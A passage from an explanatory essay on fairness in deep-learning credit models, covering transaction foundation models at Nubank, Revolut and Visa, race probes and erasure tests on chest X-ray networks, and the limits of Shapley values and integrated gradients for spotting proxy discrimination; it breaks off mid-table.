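Other financial companies are building similar systems. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of models for the financial app Revolut, pre-trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users in 111 countries. The events include payments, trades, taps in the app and messages from the company. During pre-training, the network learns to fill in hidden tokens. The largest version, once adapted to credit scoring, had an AUC 12.4 percent higher than that of a model built only for that task.

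A reviewer could read all of PRAGMA's field names in a few minutes, since there are only about 60, but could not read all the text inside the fields that quickly. That text seems to affect credit predictions. When Ostroukhov and colleagues replaced their own text processing with a language model already trained on other text, the AUC for credit scoring rose by a further 2.8 percent. Such a model may have associations with a word like "parish" that it would never have learned from the bank's own records. Nubank saw no such benefit when it tried general-purpose language models in nuFormer, so it isn't clear how much this outside knowledge usually helps.

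*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a Visa model trained on about six billion transactions from 30 million cardholders. The model detects abnormal card use and helps recommend merchants. It does not score credit, and Visa had not yet put it into full production. It takes in 5 attributes that stay fixed for each card and 16 that vary by transaction, but Visa keeps their names confidential because the project is sensitive, so outsiders cannot see what the inputs are. A bank can keep a scorecard's inputs secret just as easily, so this secrecy is not a result of deep learning.

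Yeh and colleagues show some of what the model learned by plotting samples of 500 merchants according to the numbers that training assigned to them. Merchants from the same country clustered together, with continental Europe in one large group and the United States and Canada in another. In a second plot, drugstores were near grocery stores. A reviewer who saw only "merchant ID" on a list of inputs would not know that the trained model's representation of each merchant contains its location and line of business, because the ID number means nothing by itself.

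The three papers measure accuracy and business value, but none reports a fairness test, such as a comparison of scores, approvals or errors between men and women or between other protected groups. Ostroukhov and colleagues mention that regulation limits which features a company can use for certain decisions, but they don't say which features they left out of credit scoring. The companies may run fairness tests that they don't publish. On its engineering blog, Nubank says its models must pass several rounds of validation to comply with regulations and internal standards. Nu also says that nuFormer's precision lets it lend safely to customers whom cruder models would have excluded, but it doesn't say who those customers are.

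*Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (2024) measures how results differ between groups for fraud-detection models trained with and without gender as an input. It uses two public datasets that record cardholders' gender. The models are boosted trees with hand-designed features, but the same basic test would work equally well on a transformer because it needs only the models' outputs and the cardholders' gender.

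### What people still choose

End-to-end learning leaves many decisions to people, such as which records to use, and a reviewer can question all of them. Nubank drew on three financial products and found that adding the third could make predictions worse, because its transactions displaced more useful ones from the model's limited window. The bank now plans to include customers' behavior in its app. Before training starts, a reviewer could ask whether the way someone navigates a banking app should influence their credit.

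Engineers also decide how to turn records into tokens. nuFormer has 73 tokens for sign, amount and date, few enough to read in a minute. Including the payment description is one more choice, and it gives the model the name of every church, clinic and club that appears in a customer's account. Nubank could leave the description out, or replace it with a broad category such as "groceries", and measure how much accuracy the model lost. The 2,048-token window could also matter. If a customer's payments have long descriptions, fewer payments will fit, so the model will have a shorter history for that customer.

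Whether a model is acceptable also depends on what it predicts. Revolut's engineers adapted PRAGMA to six tasks, including estimating the chance that a customer will default or generate a profit. A reviewer might accept the prediction of default as a basis for lending but reject the prediction of profit, since a customer can be profitable because she pays a lot in fees. Both predictions use the same pre-trained network, so approving it for one use does not settle whether it is acceptable for another.

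The training population deserves at least as much attention. Amazon's résumés came mostly from men, which anyone could have discovered by counting them before the team built a model. Lenders have a similar problem because they see defaults only among people they lent to. A bank that used to reject most applicants from one neighborhood will have few examples of how reliably people there repay. PRAGMA also leaves out users with no recorded events.

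A reviewer can still go through all 291 of Nubank's named features, ask why each one was included, and test whether they jointly predict a protected attribute.

These choices are much coarser than the lines of a scorecard. Reviewers can find out that descriptions go into the model and argue for removing them. If the descriptions stay, no list will show which ones raised or lowered a customer's score.

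### Where the list survives

Most credit scoring research still concerns models with named inputs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes boosted trees, often combined with a method for explaining their predictions afterward, as the standard choice for highly accurate scorecards. Logistic regression remains an important reference model for regulators and the industry. According to the paper, deep learning has been most useful in credit for text, networks of borrowers and data that changes over time.

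That may be changing, but the list of inputs would remain. Baesens and colleagues compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, and two neural networks, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, had the best average results. Networks of this type learn from large collections of tables, many of them synthetic, and then make predictions from a lender's own table of past borrowers without further training. Because that table has named columns, a bank can switch to one of these networks and still give the reviewer the same list of inputs. The network forms its own internal features from those columns, so the reviewer can't see how the model combines them, as is already the case with boosted trees.

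The second premise is therefore too broad. A lender that adopts deep learning loses its named features only where it replaces them with raw records. Nubank has replaced the features for much of its customers' spending and kept the others in its table.

### Searching the raw records

Engineers can also inspect raw records without understanding the network that learns from them. Nubank has more than 100 billion transactions, too many for anyone to read, but a computer can search them for "parish" or "clinic" in minutes or hours. The bank already monitors every input field, including the descriptions, for changes over time. When it compared current records with older copies, it found that early repayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases were changing the dates of past transactions, which leaked information about the future into the training data.

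A keyword search will miss a lot, because bank descriptions are full of abbreviations, reference numbers and processing codes. *CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a better tool, a system at the business lender Slope that uses a language model to convert each raw description into the name of the other party, a category and a subcategory. A reviewer with a similar tool could list every category in a bank's data and ask the bank to remove religious organizations and medical clinics before training. This would restore something close to the old list, and it would apply to the data the network takes in.

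Slope uses a neural network to produce named quantities, such as the probability that a particular customer will pay a business again and the likely date, and feeds them into its existing credit models. In a test on real applications, using these features in place of those from its older method let Slope approve 18.2 percent more applications at the same loss rate. So a lender can use a network to improve its named features instead of replacing them.

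However, labels can only be based on what the description contains. About a third of the money coming into the small businesses in Slope's data arrives as generic transfers. Wu and Huang note that a monthly transfer through the payment service Zelle could be a client's fee, a loan or money from the owner, and that often only the pattern of payments over time can distinguish them. The same would be true of transfers from a personal account to a priest identified only by name.

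Spending patterns can reveal a customer's religion even when no transaction description does. A customer who never spends money on Saturdays may be observing the Jewish Sabbath, but the only evidence is a weekly gap in the transactions. Similarly, if the woman began giving her parish $40 every Sunday and the bank deleted the descriptions from its records, her account would still show $40 going out each Sunday.

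## Whether models contain protected attributes and whether they use them

Even if a customer's weekly $40 payments reveal that she goes to church, a network trained on her account might not pick up on it or let it affect her score. The third premise, that learned features carry and use protected attributes nobody chose, therefore combines three claims:

1. The raw input contains enough information to predict the attribute.
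2. The model's learned representation still contains that information.
3. The information changes the model's decisions.

Much of the best evidence comes from chest X-rays. Hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them with patients' self-reported race, whereas lenders rarely know their customers' race.

### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a model's learned representation. Suppose a network detects disease in chest X-rays. A researcher freezes its weights, runs several thousand images through it, and saves the list of numbers it computes for each image just before its final layer. She then trains a new final layer to predict the patient's sex from those lists and tests it on other patients. If the probe's AUC is well above 0.5, the representation contains information about sex.

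The network may still ignore that information. Here is an invented representation with only two numbers per patient:

| Patient | Representation | Disease score (sum) | Probe (first minus second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | (3, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Group A, healthy | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Group B, ill | (1, 3) | 4 | −2 |
| Group B, healthy | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

The network's final layer adds the two numbers and reports disease if the total is above 2. It classifies all four patients correctly and gives both groups the same scores. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first also identifies every patient's group correctly, because the result is positive for group A and negative for group B. The disease score and the probe each use both numbers, so a reviewer can't determine whether the model uses group membership by looking for a "group" number and checking that the final layer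 ignores it.

The same representation leads to discrimination with a different final layer. If the layer uses only the first number and reports disease when it is above 1.5, it catches the ill patient in group A and misses the one in group B. The probe's result doesn't change, because the probe replaces the final layer. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) make the same point with colored shapes in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They argue that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses an attribute.

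### Race in medical images

Radiologists widely believed that no one could tell a patient's race from a scan. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained standard image networks to do it. For chest X-rays they used three large collections, and the networks did nearly as well on images from a collection they had not trained on. The researchers then looked for an obvious explanation by predicting race from other facts about the patients:

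| Basis for predicting race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammograms | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Age and breast density | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.52–0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Gichoya and colleagues next degraded the chest X-rays to find out what information the networks used. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even at 4 by 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Clipping the brightest pixels, to remove information about bone density, made little difference. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from one ninth of the image as from the whole. Covering the regions that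 heat maps marked as important still left an AUC of at least 0.67. One filter removed so much of the image that the radiologists on the team could not tell it was an X-ray, but the network still predicted race well.

This is an extreme case of a complex proxy. The information is spread across the whole image, and Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature responsible for it, so a reviewer had no specific feature to remove.

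In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience in chest imaging, to judge patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists were fairly good at judging sex, much worse at age and barely better than chance at race. A probe on CheXzero, a network trained on X-rays and their written reports, recognized Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The radiologists had never practiced the task, so people might be able to learn it.

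Later research has traced part of the signal to the way hospitals take the images. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter identified view position as a major contributor. The beam usually passes from back to front through patients who can stand, and from front to back when a portable machine is used at the bedside. If one group more often gets bedside X-rays, the view becomes a proxy for that group. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues were able to predict race using only a count of how many pixels had each shade of gray.

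Gichoya and colleagues had doubted that differences in imaging practice explained their result, because networks trained on images from a single machine or hospital location still recognized race. Both findings can be right if these differences supply part of the signal. That part is the easiest to check, because hospitals record the view position and reviewers can compare it between groups.

### Attributes unrelated to the training task

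Researchers trained the networks in the race experiments to recognize race, but the second claim concerns networks trained for other tasks. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell men from women in 23,000 photographs of faces. Gender and race were almost uncorrelated in the photographs, so learning about race would not have helped the network. A probe nevertheless predicted race from the network's representation with 62 percent accuracy, compared with 43 percent for always guessing the most common race.

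Even when a gender classifier was trained on faces of a single race, a probe could still predict race from its representation of faces of four races, with 61 to 62 percent accuracy. Balancing the training data could not have prevented this, because the data contained no racial differences.

Song and Shmatikov call this *overlearning* and found it in other kinds of data. One network predicted patients' mortality risk from medical records without their ages. A probe identified which of nine age ranges a patient belonged to 33 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for guessing. Another network predicted the star rating of Yelp reviews, and its representation helped identify which of 137 people had written each review. Song and Shmatikov suggest that some tasks require general-purpose features that inevitably serve other purposes too. For example, any set of features that reveals a person's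 gender from a photograph may also reveal something about race.

Researchers also tried to remove information about race from a network that predicts gender. They trained it against an adversary, a second network trained to predict race from the first network's representation. This censoring reduced accuracy on race from 62 to 53 percent, but a further network that partly reversed it raised accuracy to 59 percent. In a network that estimated the age of Twitter users, similar censoring reduced accuracy on age from 76 to 58 percent and barely hid who had written the tweets.

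These comparisons use guessing as the baseline, so they don't show how much of the information came from training. A photograph contains information about race before any network processes it, and some of that information may pass through the network.

### Whether disease models use race

The concern that models use protected attributes came from evidence of unequal errors. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari et al., 2021) showed that X-ray models wrongly declared Black, female and younger patients healthy more often than others. Gichoya and colleagues connected this with their own result and wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability". Their experiments showed that race was available to the models, and the earlier research showed that errors differed by race, but neither showed that the availability of race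 caused the difference in errors.

Glocker and colleagues examined whether disease-detection networks encode race and use it in their predictions. They used the same kind of network and two of the same collections, CheXpert from Stanford and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, which together contain about 310,000 scans. They first put probes on a network trained to detect disease. On CheXpert, the probe recognized Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, which might suggest that the network had learned about race.

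They then repeated the test on a network trained only on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and again got an AUC of 0.78. A third network, untrained and with random weights, gave 0.67. Most of what the probe found was therefore information in the X-rays that almost any network would preserve. Without such baselines, a probe's AUC is weak evidence of what a model has learned from its task.

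In another test, the researchers trained one network to predict disease, race and sex together. It detected disease no better than the network trained on disease alone, which suggests that information about race and sex didn't help. Its AUC for recognizing race was about 0.17 higher, so the disease network had kept far less information about race than it could have. In the combined network, the direction along which representations of ill and healthy patients differed most was at right angles to the main directions for sex and race, as in the two-number example.

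Glocker and colleagues also re-examined the unequal errors. In MIMIC-CXR, the network wrongly reported "no finding" for 25 percent of Black patients' scans that showed some abnormality, compared with 19 percent for white patients. But the Black patients were younger on average and more often had clear scans. When the test patients were resampled so that the groups matched in age and disease prevalence, the rates were 21 and 20 percent in MIMIC-CXR, and the gap disappeared in CheXpert.

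One disparity remained after resampling. On the resampled CheXpert data, the network found 72 percent of cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in Black patients and 78 percent in white patients. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that race information caused this, but they could not rule it out, because their visual inspection of the representation could miss weak effects. Another possible cause is that doctors had misdiagnosed some groups more often, which would make the labels wrong in a way that resampling would not correct.

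*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined a *foundation model*, a large network that others adapt to their own tasks. The model was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, and its representations differed more between racial groups than those of the ordinary disease network.

MIT researchers found that the models that best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest fairness gaps, and they suspect that the models take "demographic shortcuts" (MIT News, 2024). This correlation across models suggests that they use demographic information, but it could have another cause. To test for use directly, researchers have to remove the information and see what changes.

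### Erasing race from the representation

For two groups, the simplest method of removal is to shift the representations until both groups have the same average:

new representation = old representation − group average + overall average

In the two-number example, the average is (2, 0) for group A, (0, 2) for group B and (1, 1) overall. After the shift, both ill patients are at (2, 2) and both healthy patients at (0, 0), so the probe can no longer distinguish the groups. The final layer that adds the numbers gives the same scores as before, 4 and 0, which shows it never used the group. The final layer that uses only the first number now catches both ill patients instead of one. Its decisions change because it had been using the group.

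Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, ran a test of this kind on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. They took representations from six foundation models, removed one attribute at a time, retrained a simple final classifier, and measured how much worse it became at detecting ten findings such as pneumonia. They did this for 24 attributes, including these:

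| Attribute | AUC of the probe | Average loss of AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Black or white race | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The probe detected sex most easily, but removing sex barely reduced the classifier's performance. Heart failure was harder to detect, yet removing it reduced performance at least twelve times as much as removing race did. The strength of an attribute's association with the finding in the patient records predicted these losses better than the probe did, and explained about half the variation in them. Heart failure causes fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart, so information about it helps a classifier detect those conditions.

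Removing race also barely changed the differences between racial groups. The average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest AUC was 0.071 before removal and 0.070 after. When Kim and colleagues removed heart failure and atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, the gap widened to 0.079.

They conclude that a model can produce unequal results for racial groups without relying on race in a way that linear removal would detect. But they retrained the classifier after each removal, so the test shows whether diagnosis requires the information. The original classifier might have used race, and the retrained one might have relied on other features that worked equally well. A gap in AUC is also a poor measure of one important kind of discrimination.

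### Equal rankings with unequal errors

If a model added 10 points to every white patient's disease score, the ranking among white patients would stay the same, and so would their AUC, which depends only on the ranking. But a hospital that flags everyone above a fixed score would flag many more healthy white patients.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found a pattern like this in chest X-ray models. They built 117 of them, one for each combination of nine public image networks and 13 findings, and gave each model one decision threshold for all patients. They then compared racial groups within each of two hospitals:

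| | Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | Stanford (CheXpert) |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant race difference in AUC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| Models with a significant race difference in false positives | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median difference in false positives per 100 healthy scans | 12 | 6 |

The group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the most missed findings, so fewer false positives did not mean better care. Among patients under 40 in Boston, the median model wrongly flagged 13% of Hispanic patients' scans that did not have the finding in question, compared with 28% of white patients'. But it detected only 50% of findings in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in white patients.

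The differences in false positives hardly depended on the choice of network. Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 more networks on X-rays, some with equal numbers of images from each racial category and some with demographic words deleted from the accompanying reports, and the differences remained. They remained even with a randomly initialized network, so their cause isn't something that only a trained network picks up. The final classifiers could still be using race information, since Glocker and colleagues recovered some from random networks too.

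The zeros in the table do not rule out moderate gaps. In Boston, the median difference in AUC was 0.060, but a difference had to reach about 0.082 to count as significant. Chance alone would produce a difference of about 0.046 between the best and worst groups. The gap of 0.071 that Kim and colleagues could not narrow came from the same hospital and may also have been largely noise, which erasure cannot remove.

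Thresholds are easier to change than networks. Lotter reduced the underdiagnosis gap between racial groups by setting a separate threshold for each view position, which doesn't require knowing anyone's race.

### Where erasure changed the results

Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, combined erasure with measurements of error rates at a threshold. They used least-squares concept erasure (*LEACE*), which calculates in one step how to remove an attribute from a representation. After the removal, no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the data used for the calculation. They erased sex, race and age together from the representations of 15,000 CheXpert patients, then retrained small neural networks to make the diagnoses.

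They measured underdiagnosis, the share of scans showing disease that a model classifies as clear. With representations from BiomedCLIP, a general biomedical network, the rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group before erasure and 5.4 points higher after. With RAD-DINO, a network specialized in X-rays, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. Erasure lowered overall AUC by about 0.02 with BiomedCLIP and 0.01 with RAD-DINO.

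The results for race are less clear. With BiomedCLIP, the gap between Black and white patients fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points, but the uncertainty range included the possibility of no change. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 10.6 to 9.6 points.

This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who removed age together with heart failure and atrial fibrillation and saw no systematic change in the gaps between age groups. However, they measured those gaps in AUC, which can stay the same while error rates at a threshold change. Both studies found that models use age. Removing age alone lowered the AUC of Kim and colleagues' classifiers by 0.012, far more than removing race or sex did. A model that has learned that young people are usually healthy will tend to miss disease in the young, and erasing age partly corrects that. Using age isn't necessarily wrong in medicine, though, and erasing it has side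 effects. With BiomedCLIP, erasure moved patients of 80 and over from a slightly lower underdiagnosis rate than the largest age group to a slightly higher one.

Linear erasure also leaves a lot of information that a nonlinear model can recover. After LEACE, a small neural network could still predict sex from RAD-DINO's representations with an AUC of 0.994. The earlier example of the two yes-or-no questions shows how this is possible. Both groups had the same average answer to each question, so linear erasure would remove nothing, yet a network that checks whether the answers match would identify everyone's group.

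Kim and colleagues therefore repeated their test on five attributes with a nonlinear form of erasure. Sex and race still mattered least, but their effect was not quite zero. A more flexible classifier than the one they used might make more use of the information that remains after erasure.

### Removing the information from the image

Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, tried to keep race out of the network in the first place. They trained disease networks on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs, or with everything outside the lungs blacked out, and tested them at the other hospital:

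| Training images | Probe AUC for race | Diagnostic AUC | Average race gap in diagnostic AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Cropped | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the probe's AUC and reduced accuracy only slightly. But blacking out removed more information about race and did not narrow the gap. At the hospital that supplied the training data, cropping did not reduce the race information, and the gap was slightly larger than with unaltered images. If encoded race were causing the gaps, they should have narrowed as the race information decreased.

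### What this means for a loan model

Banks could run similar tests. If Nubank had a sample of customers whose sex it knew, it could erase sex from nuFormer's representations, retrain the final layers and count how many credit decisions changed. Researchers have tried a related approach with race and gender in language models.

The X-ray results aren't enough to predict what Nubank would find. Most of the erasure tests used frozen representations with small classifiers on top, whereas Nubank trained the parts of nuFormer together. nuFormer may also rely on protected attributes to a different degree, because the X-ray models relied most on attributes closely associated with the diagnosis. Sex is a weak predictor of whether a patient has pneumonia. If one group of borrowers defaulted more often in a bank's records, perhaps because the bank had charged them higher rates, group membership would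 help to predict default, and a network could reduce its training error by using it.

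## Attribution methods and the limits of scoring inputs

The erasure experiments required patients' recorded race or sex and access to the network's internal representation, and an auditor often has neither. An *attribution method* scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. It needs no information about anyone's group, and some versions need only the model's outputs. If it worked perfectly, it would list points for each input to a neural network, as a scorecard does. It is therefore a natural first test of the fourth premise, that interpretability methods do not fully restore what reviewers could once see.

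### Shapley values

The best-known attribution method comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's reward fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated a model's features as the team and its prediction as the reward. They named their version SHAP. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

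Here F is the set of all features and |F| is the number of features. S is a group of features that leaves out i, and the sum (Σ) runs over every such group. The term v(S) is the model's average output when only the applicant's values for the features in S are known, so the last bracket is the change in that average when the value of i is also known. The exclamation marks are factorials (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which those in S come first and i comes next.

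An analyst reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much the average prediction changes when feature i is revealed, and averages that change over every possible order.

On a scorecard, the most common version of SHAP reproduces the points column, with each entry measured from the average across applicants. The invented scorecard from earlier adds 10 points for a ZIP code on list 1 and subtracts 10 for one on list 2. If 40 percent of applicants live in list 2 areas and the rest in list 1 areas, the average is +2 points, so an applicant from a list 2 area gets a Shapley value of −12 for her ZIP code.

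Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores has three properties: the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average one, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to rely on it more. To an auditor, these scores therefore seem to account for the whole prediction without arbitrary choices.

The exact calculation takes a lot of computation. The 16 features on Bücker and colleagues' scorecard can form 65,536 groups, and Nubank's 291 named features can form more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. In practice, software estimates the scores from a sample of groups.

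### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed a cheaper method for neural networks. It starts from a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and adds up the effect of each feature along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

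In this formula F is the network, x is the real input and x′ is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly, and the integral averages that rate along the line.

The averaging solves a problem with using the gradient alone. Suppose a model's approval score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as monthly income goes from zero to $5,000, then stays at 1. For an applicant who earns $10,000, the gradient is zero, because a small raise or pay cut would not change the score. Income would seem not to matter, though it accounts for the whole score. Integrated gradients covers the range from zero to $10,000 and gives income an attribution score of 1.

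Like Shapley values, these scores add up to a set total, which in this case is the difference between the outputs at the real input and at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues report that the method needs only 20 to 300 gradient calculations, even for an image with thousands of pixels.

The two methods can disagree even when the model is fully understood. Suppose a model's output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline sets both to 0, and an applicant's numbers are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline to the applicant. Shapley values give each number half, because neither raises the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its type to treat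 interchangeable inputs alike, but *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims.

### Two scores for race

SHAP also comes in two versions, and the difference between them matters most for proxies. Suppose a model predicts default when x₁ = 1, where x₁ records which of two ZIP codes an applicant lives in. The model ignores race, x₂, but the city is completely segregated, so x₁ and x₂ are always equal. Both are 1 for half of applicants. For an applicant in that half, the model's output is 1, while the average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the remaining 0.5 between ZIP code and race.

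To do that, the analyst must estimate what the model would predict for someone whose race is known but whose ZIP code is not. One version draws the missing ZIP code from all applicants, which breaks the correlation between race and ZIP code. The other draws it only from applicants of the same race, which preserves the correlation.

| What is known about the applicant | Average output, correlation broken | Average output, correlation respected |
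|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ZIP code only | 1 | 1 |
| Race only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If the attribution method breaks the correlation between ZIP code and race, learning the ZIP code adds 0.5 in either order and learning race adds nothing, so ZIP code scores 0.5 and race scores 0. If the method keeps the correlation, whichever is learned first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.25 over the two orders.

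*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses the same calculation, without the names, to argue for breaking the correlation. It argues that x₂ should score zero because the model's output does not depend on it. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP in a way that keeps the correlation, but they estimated it by assuming that the features were independent, which breaks the correlation. The paper concludes that their approximation was right and their definition wrong. A SHAP score of zero for race therefore means little unless the audit also states which version of SHAP it used.

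In *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021) argue against always giving an unused attribute a score of zero, because every model that leaves out race would then look fair, including one that redlines. Their method accounts for correlations between attributes and needs only a table of people and predictions. They applied it to COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending without using race as an input. Among 5,278 Black and white defendants in Florida, the method gave race a positive effect on the prediction for every Black defendant and a negative effect for every white one. The average effects were +0.067 and −0.101, on a scale where 1 means the tool predicted reoffending.

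Those numbers show that the predictions are associated with race, but not why. A tool that only counted prior convictions would also produce a nonzero score for race if one group had more convictions on record.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right version depends on the question. The researchers trained a simple model to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by their scores. They then set the top features to average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations, so that version is better for telling applicants what to change. The version that respects correlations can flag a sensitive feature that a model relies on indirectly, although the paper notes that an ordinary correlation analysis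 can do this too. Researchers still use both versions. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), for instance, mainly uses the one that respects correlations.

### Why neither score settles the matter

A model can have an attribution score of zero for race even when a bank is deliberately redlining. The bank might have chosen ZIP code as an input because it correlates with race, and the calculation would be the same whatever the bank's reason.

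A score of 0.25 doesn't prove discrimination either. Suppose x₁ recorded whether the applicant was behind on another loan, and in this city that happened to match race exactly. The scores would again be 0.25 and 0.25, but a lender would have a much better case for using the feature. The method doesn't account for the lender's reasons or business necessity, which may decide the legal question.

The scores also depend on which features the analyst includes. If she leaves out race, ZIP code scores 0.5 in both versions. If she includes race and a third feature that matches race exactly, the version that accounts for correlations gives each of the three about 0.17, although the model and its decisions haven't changed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that two fairness audits of one model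 could produce different numbers this way. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) warns that listing a protected attribute beside a close proxy can make the attribute look less important than it is.

Breaking the correlation requires the model's output for people who do not exist, such as a resident of one ZIP code whose race is found only in the other. A complex model may produce strange outputs for such inputs because its training data contained none, and those outputs then affect the attribution scores for real applicants.

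The ZIP code changes the decision and matches race. These two facts are more useful here than either pair of scores, and together they meet Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use. Attribution can help establish that the ZIP code changes the decision, but showing that it matches race requires data on race.

### Scores on pixels, words and payments

All the scores discussed so far belong to named features. When a model learns from raw data, attribution methods score pixels, fragments of words or single transactions instead.

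Suppose an attribution method finds that the payment "QUICKREMIT MANILA, −$200" lowered the woman's credit score more than any other item in her account. The network might have used the payment as a sign of her national origin, as evidence that she has $200 less to spend each month, or as evidence that she supports relatives. It might have used only the fact that money left the account on a Friday. Any of these could give the payment the same attribution score. The auditor can usefully learn which payment affected the credit score, but not what information the network took from it.

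Some information isn't contained in any single input. A customer who never spends money on Saturdays has no Saturday payments to score, so any score for the pattern must go to the payments around the gap. In the X-ray experiments, networks could recognize race from almost any part of the image, and a heat map could highlight the lungs, the ribs or the background without showing anything a radiologist would identify as race.

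Combinations are a problem even with two named inputs. In the earlier example of two yes-or-no questions, applicants whose answers match belong to group A. Suppose a model approves exactly those applicants, so that it approves all of group A and nobody else. The average output is 0.5, and knowing only one answer leaves it at 0.5. The Shapley values are:

| Answers | Decision | Score of first answer | Score of second answer |
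|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Approve | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Yes, no | Reject | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| No, yes | Reject | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| No, no | Approve | +0.25 | +0.25 |

A yes to the first question helps one applicant and hurts another by the same amount, so its average score is zero. Both versions of SHAP give the same scores because the two questions are independent. An auditor can see that both answers matter, but SHAP doesn't score the step that checks whether they match, which is where the model discriminates. Extensions that score pairs of features would detect this case, but they would have trouble detecting a pattern spread over hundreds of payments.

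### The impossibility theorem

An auditor might ask a simpler question, such as whether a small change in one input would change the decision. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reliably answer even that without further assumptions about the model.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a reference group or baseline. It is linear if, for any model that sums a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions, and so does the version of SHAP that breaks correlations between features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the other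 version of SHAP but did not prove it.

Other conditions apply to the data and the model. The feature must be able to vary around the applicant's value, and the reference group must include some values farther away. The model must come from a class flexible enough to behave differently near the applicant than elsewhere, as moderately sized neural networks can.

An invented example with one input shows why this causes trouble. An applicant earns $4,000 a month, and the reference group consists of equal numbers of people who earn $6,000 and $8,000. Three models give these approval scores, with straight lines between the points:

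| | $4,000 (applicant) | $6,000 | $8,000 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
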